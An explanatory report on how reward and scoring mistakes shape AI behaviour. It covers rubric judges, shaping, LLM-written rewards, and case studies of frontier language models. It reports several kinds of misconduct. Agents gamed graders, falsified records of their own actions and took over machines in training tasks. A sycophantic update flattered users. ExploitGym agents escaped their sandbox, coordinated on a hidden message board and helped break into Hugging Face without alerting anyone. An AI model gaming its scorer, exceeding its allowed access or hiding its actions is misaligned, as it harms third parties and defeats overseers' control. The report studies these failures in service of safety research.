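RLHF already includes an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences. Its Bradley–Terry formula treats people as more likely to choose the answer they really prefer, with random mistakes. The theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour still applies when people are asked what they prefer, because their answers are also behaviour. But for many questions, it is fairly safe to assume that people mostly answer correctly.

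The theorem therefore allows goals to be learned, but only after someone has decided what counts as a mistake. People don't fully agree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about why people do things, so they could supply many of the assumptions without anyone writing them down. Developers would then depend on whichever assumptions are common in that text.

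### When training finds the errors

Even a carefully learned score will overrate some answers, and training makes those answers more common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a model can produce three answers to a prompt, and the learned reward is 0.6 times an answer's true acceptability plus 0.4 times a misleading feature that raters happened to favour.

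| Answer | Chance before training | True acceptability | Misleading feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward scores the hack 0.02 points above the good answer. It still looks reliable before training, because it ranks good answers above mediocre ones, hacks are rare, and its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88. The next table shows the results of the earlier training formula as β increases.

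| β | Share of hacks | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.575 | 0.789 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate training helps because it replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once few mediocre answers are left, further training mostly replaces good answers with hacks, and above a β of about 120 the model is worse than before training. The average reward rises in every row, so developers can't tell from it that they should stop at a β of 30.

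Gans recommends weaker optimisation when developers are unsure of the reward. Gans would also keep the model's answers varied where possible, then apply preferences by ranking or filtering the answers. A ranking is easier to revise than a trained model, but it doesn't remove the error in the reward. If developers sample 100 answers and keep the one with the highest reward, they will get the hack about 87 percent of the time.

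Developers can also keep collecting judgments during training, as Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. At a β of 30, hacks make up 7 percent of the answers, so raters would see many of them and could mark them down. More comparisons may be enough to repair a learned score, whereas repairing a written one requires someone to diagnose the fault and change the rule.

Collecting new comparisons works if the raters can tell that the hack is bad. If a mistake they share makes it look good, new comparisons will confirm the error. The dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim points out that continued feedback can strengthen misleading answers that raters miss, which is similar to Byrnes's argument about unnoticed lies.

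### Written principles applied by a model

Another approach is to write principles in ordinary language and have a model apply them. Constitutional AI uses one general list of principles for every task, while rubrics usually give separate criteria for each prompt. A rubric can require a clear explanation without defining "clear", because the model that applies the rubric has learned roughly what people mean by the word.

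In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on medical and science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, using a second model to judge whether the first model's answers met each criterion. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions.

With a weak judge, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Near the start of medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39 percent of the credits the judge had newly given, rising to 65 percent by the end. Often a criterion required two things and the judge had given credit for only one. With a better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Judges also have general biases, such as overrating long answers, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based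 Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The better judge didn't correct for what the rubrics left out. The three stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

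A likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false claims. An answer with four of the facts and no false claims scores 5 out of 10, while one with eight of the facts and several false claims scores 8.

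This resembles the missing-attribute problem in the driving rewards. Software generated the rubrics in this experiment, but the physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics also put about 76 percent of the weight on including particular content.

The judges that worked without rubrics were also models, so they may have had their own biases. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and didn't test whether a different balance of criteria would help. But the same models reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubrics, which is hard to explain if the rubrics captured what makes an answer good.

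Researchers have started to test repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. This raised the scores a stronger judge gave the model by up to 3 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on another, but the method can't supply a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubrics before training begins.

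### What people still have to choose

Developers who learn the goal from people's judgments have fewer numbers to choose, but they must choose what evidence to collect, including who the raters are. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its own researchers, and that about half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi. In 2023, they knew of no public research on how the wording of raters' instructions affects the result. Leike and colleagues deliberately left open whose preferences a system should learn.

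Developers also choose which pairs people compare and how hard to optimise. In Gans's example, only about 4 percent of random pairs would include the hack, so a small set of comparisons might miss it. How hard developers optimise determines whether training helps or harms in the same example.

Inverse reward design involves less obvious choices. A cautious robot needs a baseline to compare its plans with, such as staying where it is or doing what it usually did in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of baseline substantially affected how well the robot avoided lava. They used the one that worked best in their tests, a form of trial and error.

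These choices seem easier to get right than the weights in a driving reward. There are fewer of them, and developers can reuse many across tasks, so they can spend more time on each one. Raters also don't need to predict how an algorithm will respond to a number, which many participants in the Hungry Thirsty experiment got wrong. For tasks where people can see whether a result is good, learning from their judgments is probably the better method.

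But mistakes in these choices can be harder to find. An engineer who reads a driving reward can work out that it penalises crashes too lightly, but a mistake that all the raters share doesn't show up as disagreement in the data. To find it, developers need another source of information, such as what happened when people followed the model's advice, or the opinion of an expert who wasn't a rater.

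## How far do better tools, or machines that write the reward, help?

Many participants in the Hungry Thirsty experiment spoiled the score by adding bonuses to it, even though they knew what the agent was supposed to do. Since 1999, designers have had a way to add bonuses safely.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the situation is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

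bonus = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the agent starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next subtracts it. The same happens to every later term, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. The bonuses therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best.

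Knox's example of an agent that walks back and forth shows the difference this makes. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.9, and the agent starts three steps away. Walking straight there earns bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which total 3 after discounting. Stepping forward and back forever earns alternating bonuses of 1.2 and −0.7, which also total 3 after discounting. Both courses earn the same total bonus, so only the original reward determines which is better. The bonuses still help the agent learn, because its first step earns 1.2 if it moves towards the goal and −0.6 if it moves away.

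The bonus cancels out completely only if the behaviour goes on forever or ends in a situation with a potential of 0. If a timer stops the agent partway, some of the bonus remains unless the designers set the final potential to 0.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy come out best unless the designers know more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why the safe kind is harmless. For several common algorithms, adding these bonuses has the same effect as changing the agent's initial guesses about how much reward each action will bring, and experience can correct those guesses if they are bad.

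Potential-based shaping would have prevented some of the failures in earlier sections. A Hungry Thirsty participant who wanted to encourage drinking could have given a higher potential to states where the agent isn't thirsty. The agent would gain reward when it drank and lose about as much when it became thirsty again, so standing at the water would earn nothing extra.

But the method preserves the original reward's ranking, including its mistakes. The CARLA driving reward gives about 500 points more for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Potential-based bonuses would not change that gap, because both cases start in the same place.

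### Scoring the score

To find out whether the original reward is right, designers have to compare it with something. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes comparing it with a person's judgments. Someone ranks a set of behaviours, the designer ranks the same behaviours by their return, and the *trajectory alignment coefficient* measures how well the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

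P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X and Y count the pairs tied in only one of the rankings. Without ties, the formula is P minus Q, divided by the number of pairs. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the paper's example, a car can drive safely, stay parked, crash, or drive in a way that ends in a crash 10 percent of the time. Most people would rank safe driving first, then staying parked, then the risky driving, then the certain crash. The reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Risky driving therefore averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the score for staying parked. The reward ranks that pair wrongly and the other five correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The table adds two invented crash scores for comparison.

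| Return for a crash | Average return for risky driving | Pairs in the right order | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −1 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| −50 | 4 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 4 of 6 | 0.33 |

The coefficient measures only tested agreement, so a reward can score perfectly and still have flaws nobody tested for. With −100 for a crash, a car that crashes on 9 percent of its trips still earns 0.1 on average, more than a parked one. The coefficient doesn't reflect this problem if nobody asked about a 9 percent crash rate.

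It does have practical advantages. It needs no correct reward for comparison, and potential-based bonuses don't affect it as long as the behaviours in each pair start in the same way. In Hungry Thirsty, evaluating rewards with a varied set of 12 behaviours gave nearly the same results as using a set of 1,200.

### Two small studies

In the same paper's 2025 study, the 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They had an expert's ranking of the 12 behaviours and video clips of each. When the only other information they had was the rewards themselves, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. With the coefficient, they were right 93 percent of the time, and with a chart of the two rankings as well, 95 percent. They also found the task less demanding.

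The study's "expert" was the task's true measure of success, so the ranking contained no mistakes. A real expert would make some, and the study didn't count the time they would need to rank the behaviours. Choosing between two finished rewards is also much easier than writing one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants watched. Whenever participants changed a weight, they saw the new return for both clips in every pair. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

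Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20 percent in the group without it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, which is very wide. The difference passes the usual threshold for statistical significance on a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but wouldn't on a two-sided one. The individual results show how little the averages rest on:

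| Group | Landing success for each participant |
|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 0, 0, 0, 0, 99% |
| With the coefficient | 0, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100%, 100% |

A high coefficient didn't guarantee a good result either. The coefficient measures whether a reward ranks behaviour correctly, but a reward also has to be easy to learn from. One participant reached 0.73 with a reward that nearly restated the aim, giving 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. The agents landed on the pad only 17 percent of the time, probably because they landed safely too rarely to learn from the reward. Another participant's reward had a coefficient of only 0.62, but agents trained on it always landed on the pad.

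Tuning took many adjustments in both groups, an average of 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a program choose weights to match the expert's 148 comparisons as closely as possible. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70 percent of the time, about as often as the agents of participants who had the coefficient. Once someone has made the comparisons, there may be little reason to adjust the weights by hand. But people still chose the eight things to weight, and agents trained on the game's own hand-written reward, which uses the same kinds of terms, succeeded every time.

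### Showing designers what they missed

The coefficient can't help with situations that nobody thought to compare. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* uses a program to search for them. Like inverse reward design, it keeps a collection of goals that would explain the rewards the designer has written. Then it searches a large set of simulated roads for the one where the designer's next answer would narrow the collection the most. The designer sees what the car would do there and revises the reward, and the process repeats. In the earlier lava example, it would show the designer the lava in advance.

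Choosing the hardest roads works less well than the researchers' method, which chooses examples by how much they would reveal. With that method, the 14 robotics experts wrote rewards that led to fewer bad behaviours on new roads than when they were shown random roads or roads where other cars and traffic cones were closest. The crowded roads tended to repeat problems the experts had already fixed. Some of the most useful examples looked easy, including a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash. Others were near misses that broke none of the researchers' seven rules but that the experts rated as bad driving.

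This addresses one of the main weaknesses of trial and error, that designers find a fault only when they happen to meet it. But it works only if someone has built a set of simulated roads that includes the situation that matters. The experts also worked with six ready-made features in a very simple simulator. For a reinforcement learning system, the program would have to train a new agent for every goal and every situation it considered, which the researchers describe as intractable if done naively.

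Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start earlier, with the choice of what to reward. Their process has three steps:

1. List the objectives and ask why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" turns out to be about saving time. Then find something measurable for each basic objective, such as trip duration.
2. Draw a diagram of which measurements cause which others, and use it to find the cheapest set that covers everything important without counting anything twice.
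3. Ask a person to choose between pairs of invented outcomes, and use the answers to set the weights.

In the last step, each question roughly halves the remaining possible weights. If only one trade-off is unknown, ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold. Asking these questions is a much better way to choose a crash penalty than picking a number that looks severe, because people directly compare the outcomes the penalty is meant to balance.

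Shi and Knox report no experiment, so nobody knows yet whether people write better rewards this way. The questions never overlap, so a person's answers can't contradict each other. This simplifies the mathematics, but it also means that one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights without anyone noticing. The measurements can be wrong too. One of their examples uses peak acceleration to stand for collisions, but a heavy car that hits a pedestrian may barely slow down.

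### Rewards written by language models

All these tools leave a person in charge of the reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the job to GPT-4. Their system works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 reward programs.
2. The system trains an agent on each program that runs.
3. A separate measure of success, such as whether the robot completed the task, scores each agent.
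4. GPT-4 receives the best program, its score and a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The loop ran for five rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole process five times, producing up to 400 reward programs for each task. On 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks, the best program trained better agents than the expert-written reward that came with the task. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage, but the experts probably hadn't tried hundreds of versions.

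Ma and colleagues found that starting GPT-4 from the human reward gave better results than either the human reward or GPT-4's own on every task where they tried it. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. The Hungry Thirsty results fit this explanation well. Removing the summary of each part's progress lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6 percent.

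The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that another early system, Text2Reward, also matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. Later systems mainly changed how they search for a reward. According to *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), Eureka builds on the single best reward from the last batch, REvolve keeps a population of rewards and combines them, and RF-Agent explores a branching tree of revisions.

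These changes have helped less than one might expect. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best overall, but the others were hard to tell apart. The paper also tested 30 individual design choices. Only four clearly helped, including simple ones such as summarising the feedback and keeping the best version of an agent from partway through training. Two new methods that combined a few simple choices ranked first and second. Further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights in a sum and seldom changed its structure.

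The results also vary a lot from run to run. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka and their own system ten times each on five tasks, using a small, cheap language model. On every task, both systems did worse on average than the reward supplied with the simulator, though the best of the ten runs often did better. A stronger model might need fewer attempts, but anyone who picks the best of ten needs a way to identify it.

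### Who decides what counts as success?

Eureka and its successors search for

best reward = the R that maximises F(policy trained on R)

where F is the measure of success. In *Eureka*, F came with each task, and people had written it. The system doesn't check whether F is right. If F has a mistake, the search will tend to find rewards that exploit it, so the problem of writing a correct score has moved from the reward to F.

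Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want, and one of their experiments shows this. F measured speed, so the search favored rewards that made a simulated humanoid run faster. When they replaced F with written comments from a person who watched the humanoid learn to run, the resulting agent ran a little slower than the one trained on the best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it, and its gait looked safer and more stable.

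Even so, the move is useful because F only has to judge the finished behaviour, so it can be as simple as "the drawer is open". Designers add shaping to a reward because it also has to guide an agent that knows nothing yet. In the Hungry Thirsty experiment, a participant could have supplied the number of steps without hunger as F and let the machine write the bonuses. Designers could also guarantee that shaping doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, by keeping F as the reward and having the language model write only a potential. Eureka's rewards have no such guarantee, because F is only used to select among them.

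Researchers have tried to remove the human-written F. *RDA* (2026) uses a model to judge from images which parts of the task the agent completed. Cardenoso and Caarls have a language model invent measures from a description of the task, then choose the best reward by a vote among three sets of measures. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small version of Eureka's loop in which GPT-6 Astra compares the candidates without a fixed rule, though it still receives feedback from a task evaluation.

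Human-written measures tend to return at a later stage. Cardenoso and Caarls's system doesn't use one during its search, but the researchers used one to identify the best of its ten runs. One of the two new methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has no access to the benchmark's score while it runs, but the researchers chose its design by comparing the benchmark scores of 24 versions. People also write the task description. "Make the humanoid run forward as fast as possible" leaves out everything else one might want from a runner, and a model that judges success has to infer the rest.

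A model can often guess well, but the harder problem may be whether its inputs show what matters. In the same benchmark study, two of the researchers watched clips of trained agents and rated how fully they had completed the task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on simple arm movements such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for robots that care for patients and 0.26 for humanoids. A video doesn't show whether a robot is pressing too hard on someone's arm, and a model that judges from images has the same difficulty. Giving the model the force readings would help, but someone has to realise that force matters.

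The researchers' ratings also agreed less on whether an agent had done a task naturally (a correlation of 0.54) than on whether it had done the task at all (0.83). It would therefore be harder to agree on a measure of success that included how an agent should behave. The researchers expect the gap between high scores and natural behaviour to widen as automatic reward design improves, unless the search also selects for natural behaviour. That is a guess based on a small study, but it is consistent with how stronger selection affects other flawed scores.

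Some of the faults the researchers found were much more ordinary. Several task descriptions were inaccurate, and a model had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the part of the scene that mattered. They discovered the camera problem only when they watched the clips themselves.

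## What have scoring mistakes done in the training of frontier language models?

Developers train language models with learned scores, verifiers and rubrics. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, so a scoring mistake can affect many more people than one in a simulated robot's reward. OpenAI has described three such cases in detail, and most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from OpenAI.

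### An update that agreed too much

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered its users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that, among other changes, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

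Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer used to score 0.5 points more than a flattering one, and that three changes each reduce that lead by 0.2 points. Any one change would leave the honest answer 0.3 points ahead, but all three together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

The finished model also did well in OpenAI's standard tests. None of them measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released it.

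That trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that had probably caused the problem. A model that had learned to please users would do well in it.

OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and saw a problem by April 27. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. The repair was quick because OpenAI still had a good version and could restore it without first working out which part of the score was at fault. OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before each release and would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements looked good.

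### Where the goblins came from

A less serious case gives better evidence about cause. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI looked into it after complaints about the model's manner, but didn't find the numbers alarming. Later models used the words even more often.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's goblin mentions to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per answer as other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

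Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in general, which is what the reward was meant to encourage, so the comparison doesn't establish that the word itself raised the score. The result would be the same either way, because training strengthens whatever accompanies a high score.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As the model mentioned goblins more often in Nerdy answers during training, its mentions of them rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, which this reward never scored. OpenAI thinks it then included some of the model's answers in the examples it used to train later models by imitation. It found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

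OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in its coding tool. The effects of a scoring mistake can continue after the reward is removed, because they can pass from one model to the next through training data. This mistake took months to find even though anyone could see the symptom.

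### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

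METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared software service. They also got onto the internet, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

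The agents mostly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. METR used AI tools to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The tools labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. By these labels, the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. METR didn't have time to check the labels closely.

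Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. They didn't think this would be enough. Some had read the paper on ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check that each agent had found its flag in the intended way. So they looked for ways to make a stolen flag look honestly earned, and some practised falsifying the records of their own actions. Small tests of this kind appear in about 7 percent of the records.

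OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. Any agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated, so the break-in couldn't have raised any agent's score.

This is much stronger evidence that models think about their scorer than the earlier experiments, in which models rarely looked hard for the file that computed their reward. But the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a simple drive for reward. Some knowingly risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked, and a few refused to join the attack. Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so.

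### Did a score teach them to do this?

The July tasks were evaluations, which measure a model without changing it, so the agents can't have learned anything from their scores. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspected earlier in August that training was key to what went wrong, because OpenAI's timeline began with a training run in May. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 supports that suspicion.

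In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the results. The agent found a way into where the hidden copy was stored, copied the library and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a positive reward.

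Both scores depended only on the result, not on how the agent got it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Agents had also begun leaving messages for one another during training. In the first, on May 12, an agent asked for a file missing from its task. OpenAI says that training reinforced this habit too, and that this probably made the July message board a more obvious idea.

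The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is rewarded examples and rising rates, which is weaker than an experiment that changes the reward and retrains the model. METR's investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to trace the motives behind serious incidents back to training, ideally with outside researchers doing or reviewing the work.

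The agents' circumstances strongly affected whether they acted on any habit the training had left, so the reward can't be the whole cause. OpenAI found afterwards that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

The research model also did its damage without being released. A scoring mistake can evidently cause harm in the outside world during testing, if the model is capable enough to escape the test environment.

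### How OpenAI noticed, and what it changed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on duty advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out the service they were using for messages. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the vulnerability it knew about and resumed the evaluations on July 7.

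Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20. In an update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI now also requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning in training and evaluation runs where capable models use tools.

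OpenAI had such monitors before July but wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident closely, and catching a different kind of misconduct would be a harder test.

### How often do models cheat on impossible tasks?

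Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the trouble. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those tasks are 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

Other developers test this directly by giving models tasks that they can pass only by cheating. hugobowne, in *Reward Hacking*, summarises results for two Anthropic models from April 2026:

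| Type of impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction against cheating | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer, with an instruction against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row. An instruction against cheating usually helped, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction than without it when using a computer. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Anthropic has since released several newer models.

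They also measure how often a model cheats but not how serious its cheating could become. In a later system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing the uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Could anyone have written the right score?

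Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the July break-in as an extended form of reward hacking. In an essay published nine days before the OpenAI and METR reports, the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks "hacking" is a misleading word for a model doing what its score rewards. Millidge argues that people lack the information to specify a complicated goal completely, but doesn't blame the break-in on that.

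Almost any judge would have known that the break-in was wrong, but in Millidge's view that knowledge was never built into the verifier. The agents had an impossible task, no way to object, and a verifier too crude to detect that the task was impossible. Millidge writes that the setup "appears almost designed to generate reward hacking".

The later reports support most of this diagnosis. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, yet OpenAI's models had at some point found the flag in all but 198. If both figures are right, the scorer accepted unintended solutions to at least about 70 tasks.

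The evidence on whether agents would object is more mixed. One agent that thought of reporting the problem noted there was no user to tell, and another decided that reporting wasn't its job. None of the agents looked for a way to report it, so a complaints channel might have gone unused unless training had taught them to use it.

OpenAI's report also offers some evidence that the right score was hard to write. Most of the cheating OpenAI found in training was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Users often want an agent to find shortcuts like these, so it isn't obvious which ones a score should penalize. The break-in was easy to judge, but the habits behind it may have developed partly in cases that were much harder to judge.

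The sycophantic update looks more like a failure to use what people knew, since OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy and its testers had noticed something odd. The goblin case fits the other explanation better, because nobody writing a reward for playful answers would have thought to make it neutral about goblins.

### A right of appeal

Millidge proposes that an agent should be able to suspend its task at any point and appeal, claiming that the task or the verifier is broken. The agent would have to attach evidence that others can check, such as proof that a file is missing, or ask one precise question whose answer would let it continue. A separate verifier would accept the appeal, reject it or pass it to a more powerful verifier, with a person as the final judge. If the task proved impossible, the trainer would reset the attempt instead of counting it as a failure.

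Simply rewarding successful appeals would encourage agents to file as many as they could. Millidge would instead have the agent state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and then score that number with a rule such as the Brier score:

penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the real chance of success is q, the average penalty is

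(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The average penalty is smallest when p equals q, so the agent does best by being honest. If the real chance is 20 percent, saying 20 percent gives an average penalty of 0.16, while saying 90 percent gives 0.65.

Even an honest agent expects some penalty for appealing unless it is certain of the result, and it can avoid that penalty by never appealing. To correct for this, Millidge proposes asking the agent at random moments how likely an appeal would be to succeed, and penalising it if it gives a high probability but has not appealed. The trainer would also include some tasks known to be impossible, but agents might learn to recognise these, so the random checks would have to continue.

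The Brier score does less to discourage weak appeals. An agent that expects to fail its task could file an appeal with a 5 percent chance of success, report that chance honestly, and lose less than 0.05 on average for a chance to escape the failing score. Designers would have to choose one more weight by hand, the penalty for an appeal relative to a failure.

Millidge would also ask each agent, after it finished, to confess to any cheating. The trainer would reward an accurate confession separately from the work. A higher-level verifier would compare the confession with the ordinary verifier's report and audit a few random cases even when neither reported a problem. Millidge acknowledges that the higher-level verifier can also be wrong, and that the arrangement makes cheating harder but not impossible.

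Appeals should work well when a program can confirm the fault, as with the missing file in May. Millidge assumed that the July tasks were like this, obviously impossible from the start. But METR points out that it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited, which is how impossible tasks got into ExploitGym.

OpenAI is similarly making wider use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. To reward the right models, these graders need accurate information about which tasks are broken, and many failed attempts at a task aren't enough to show that it is.
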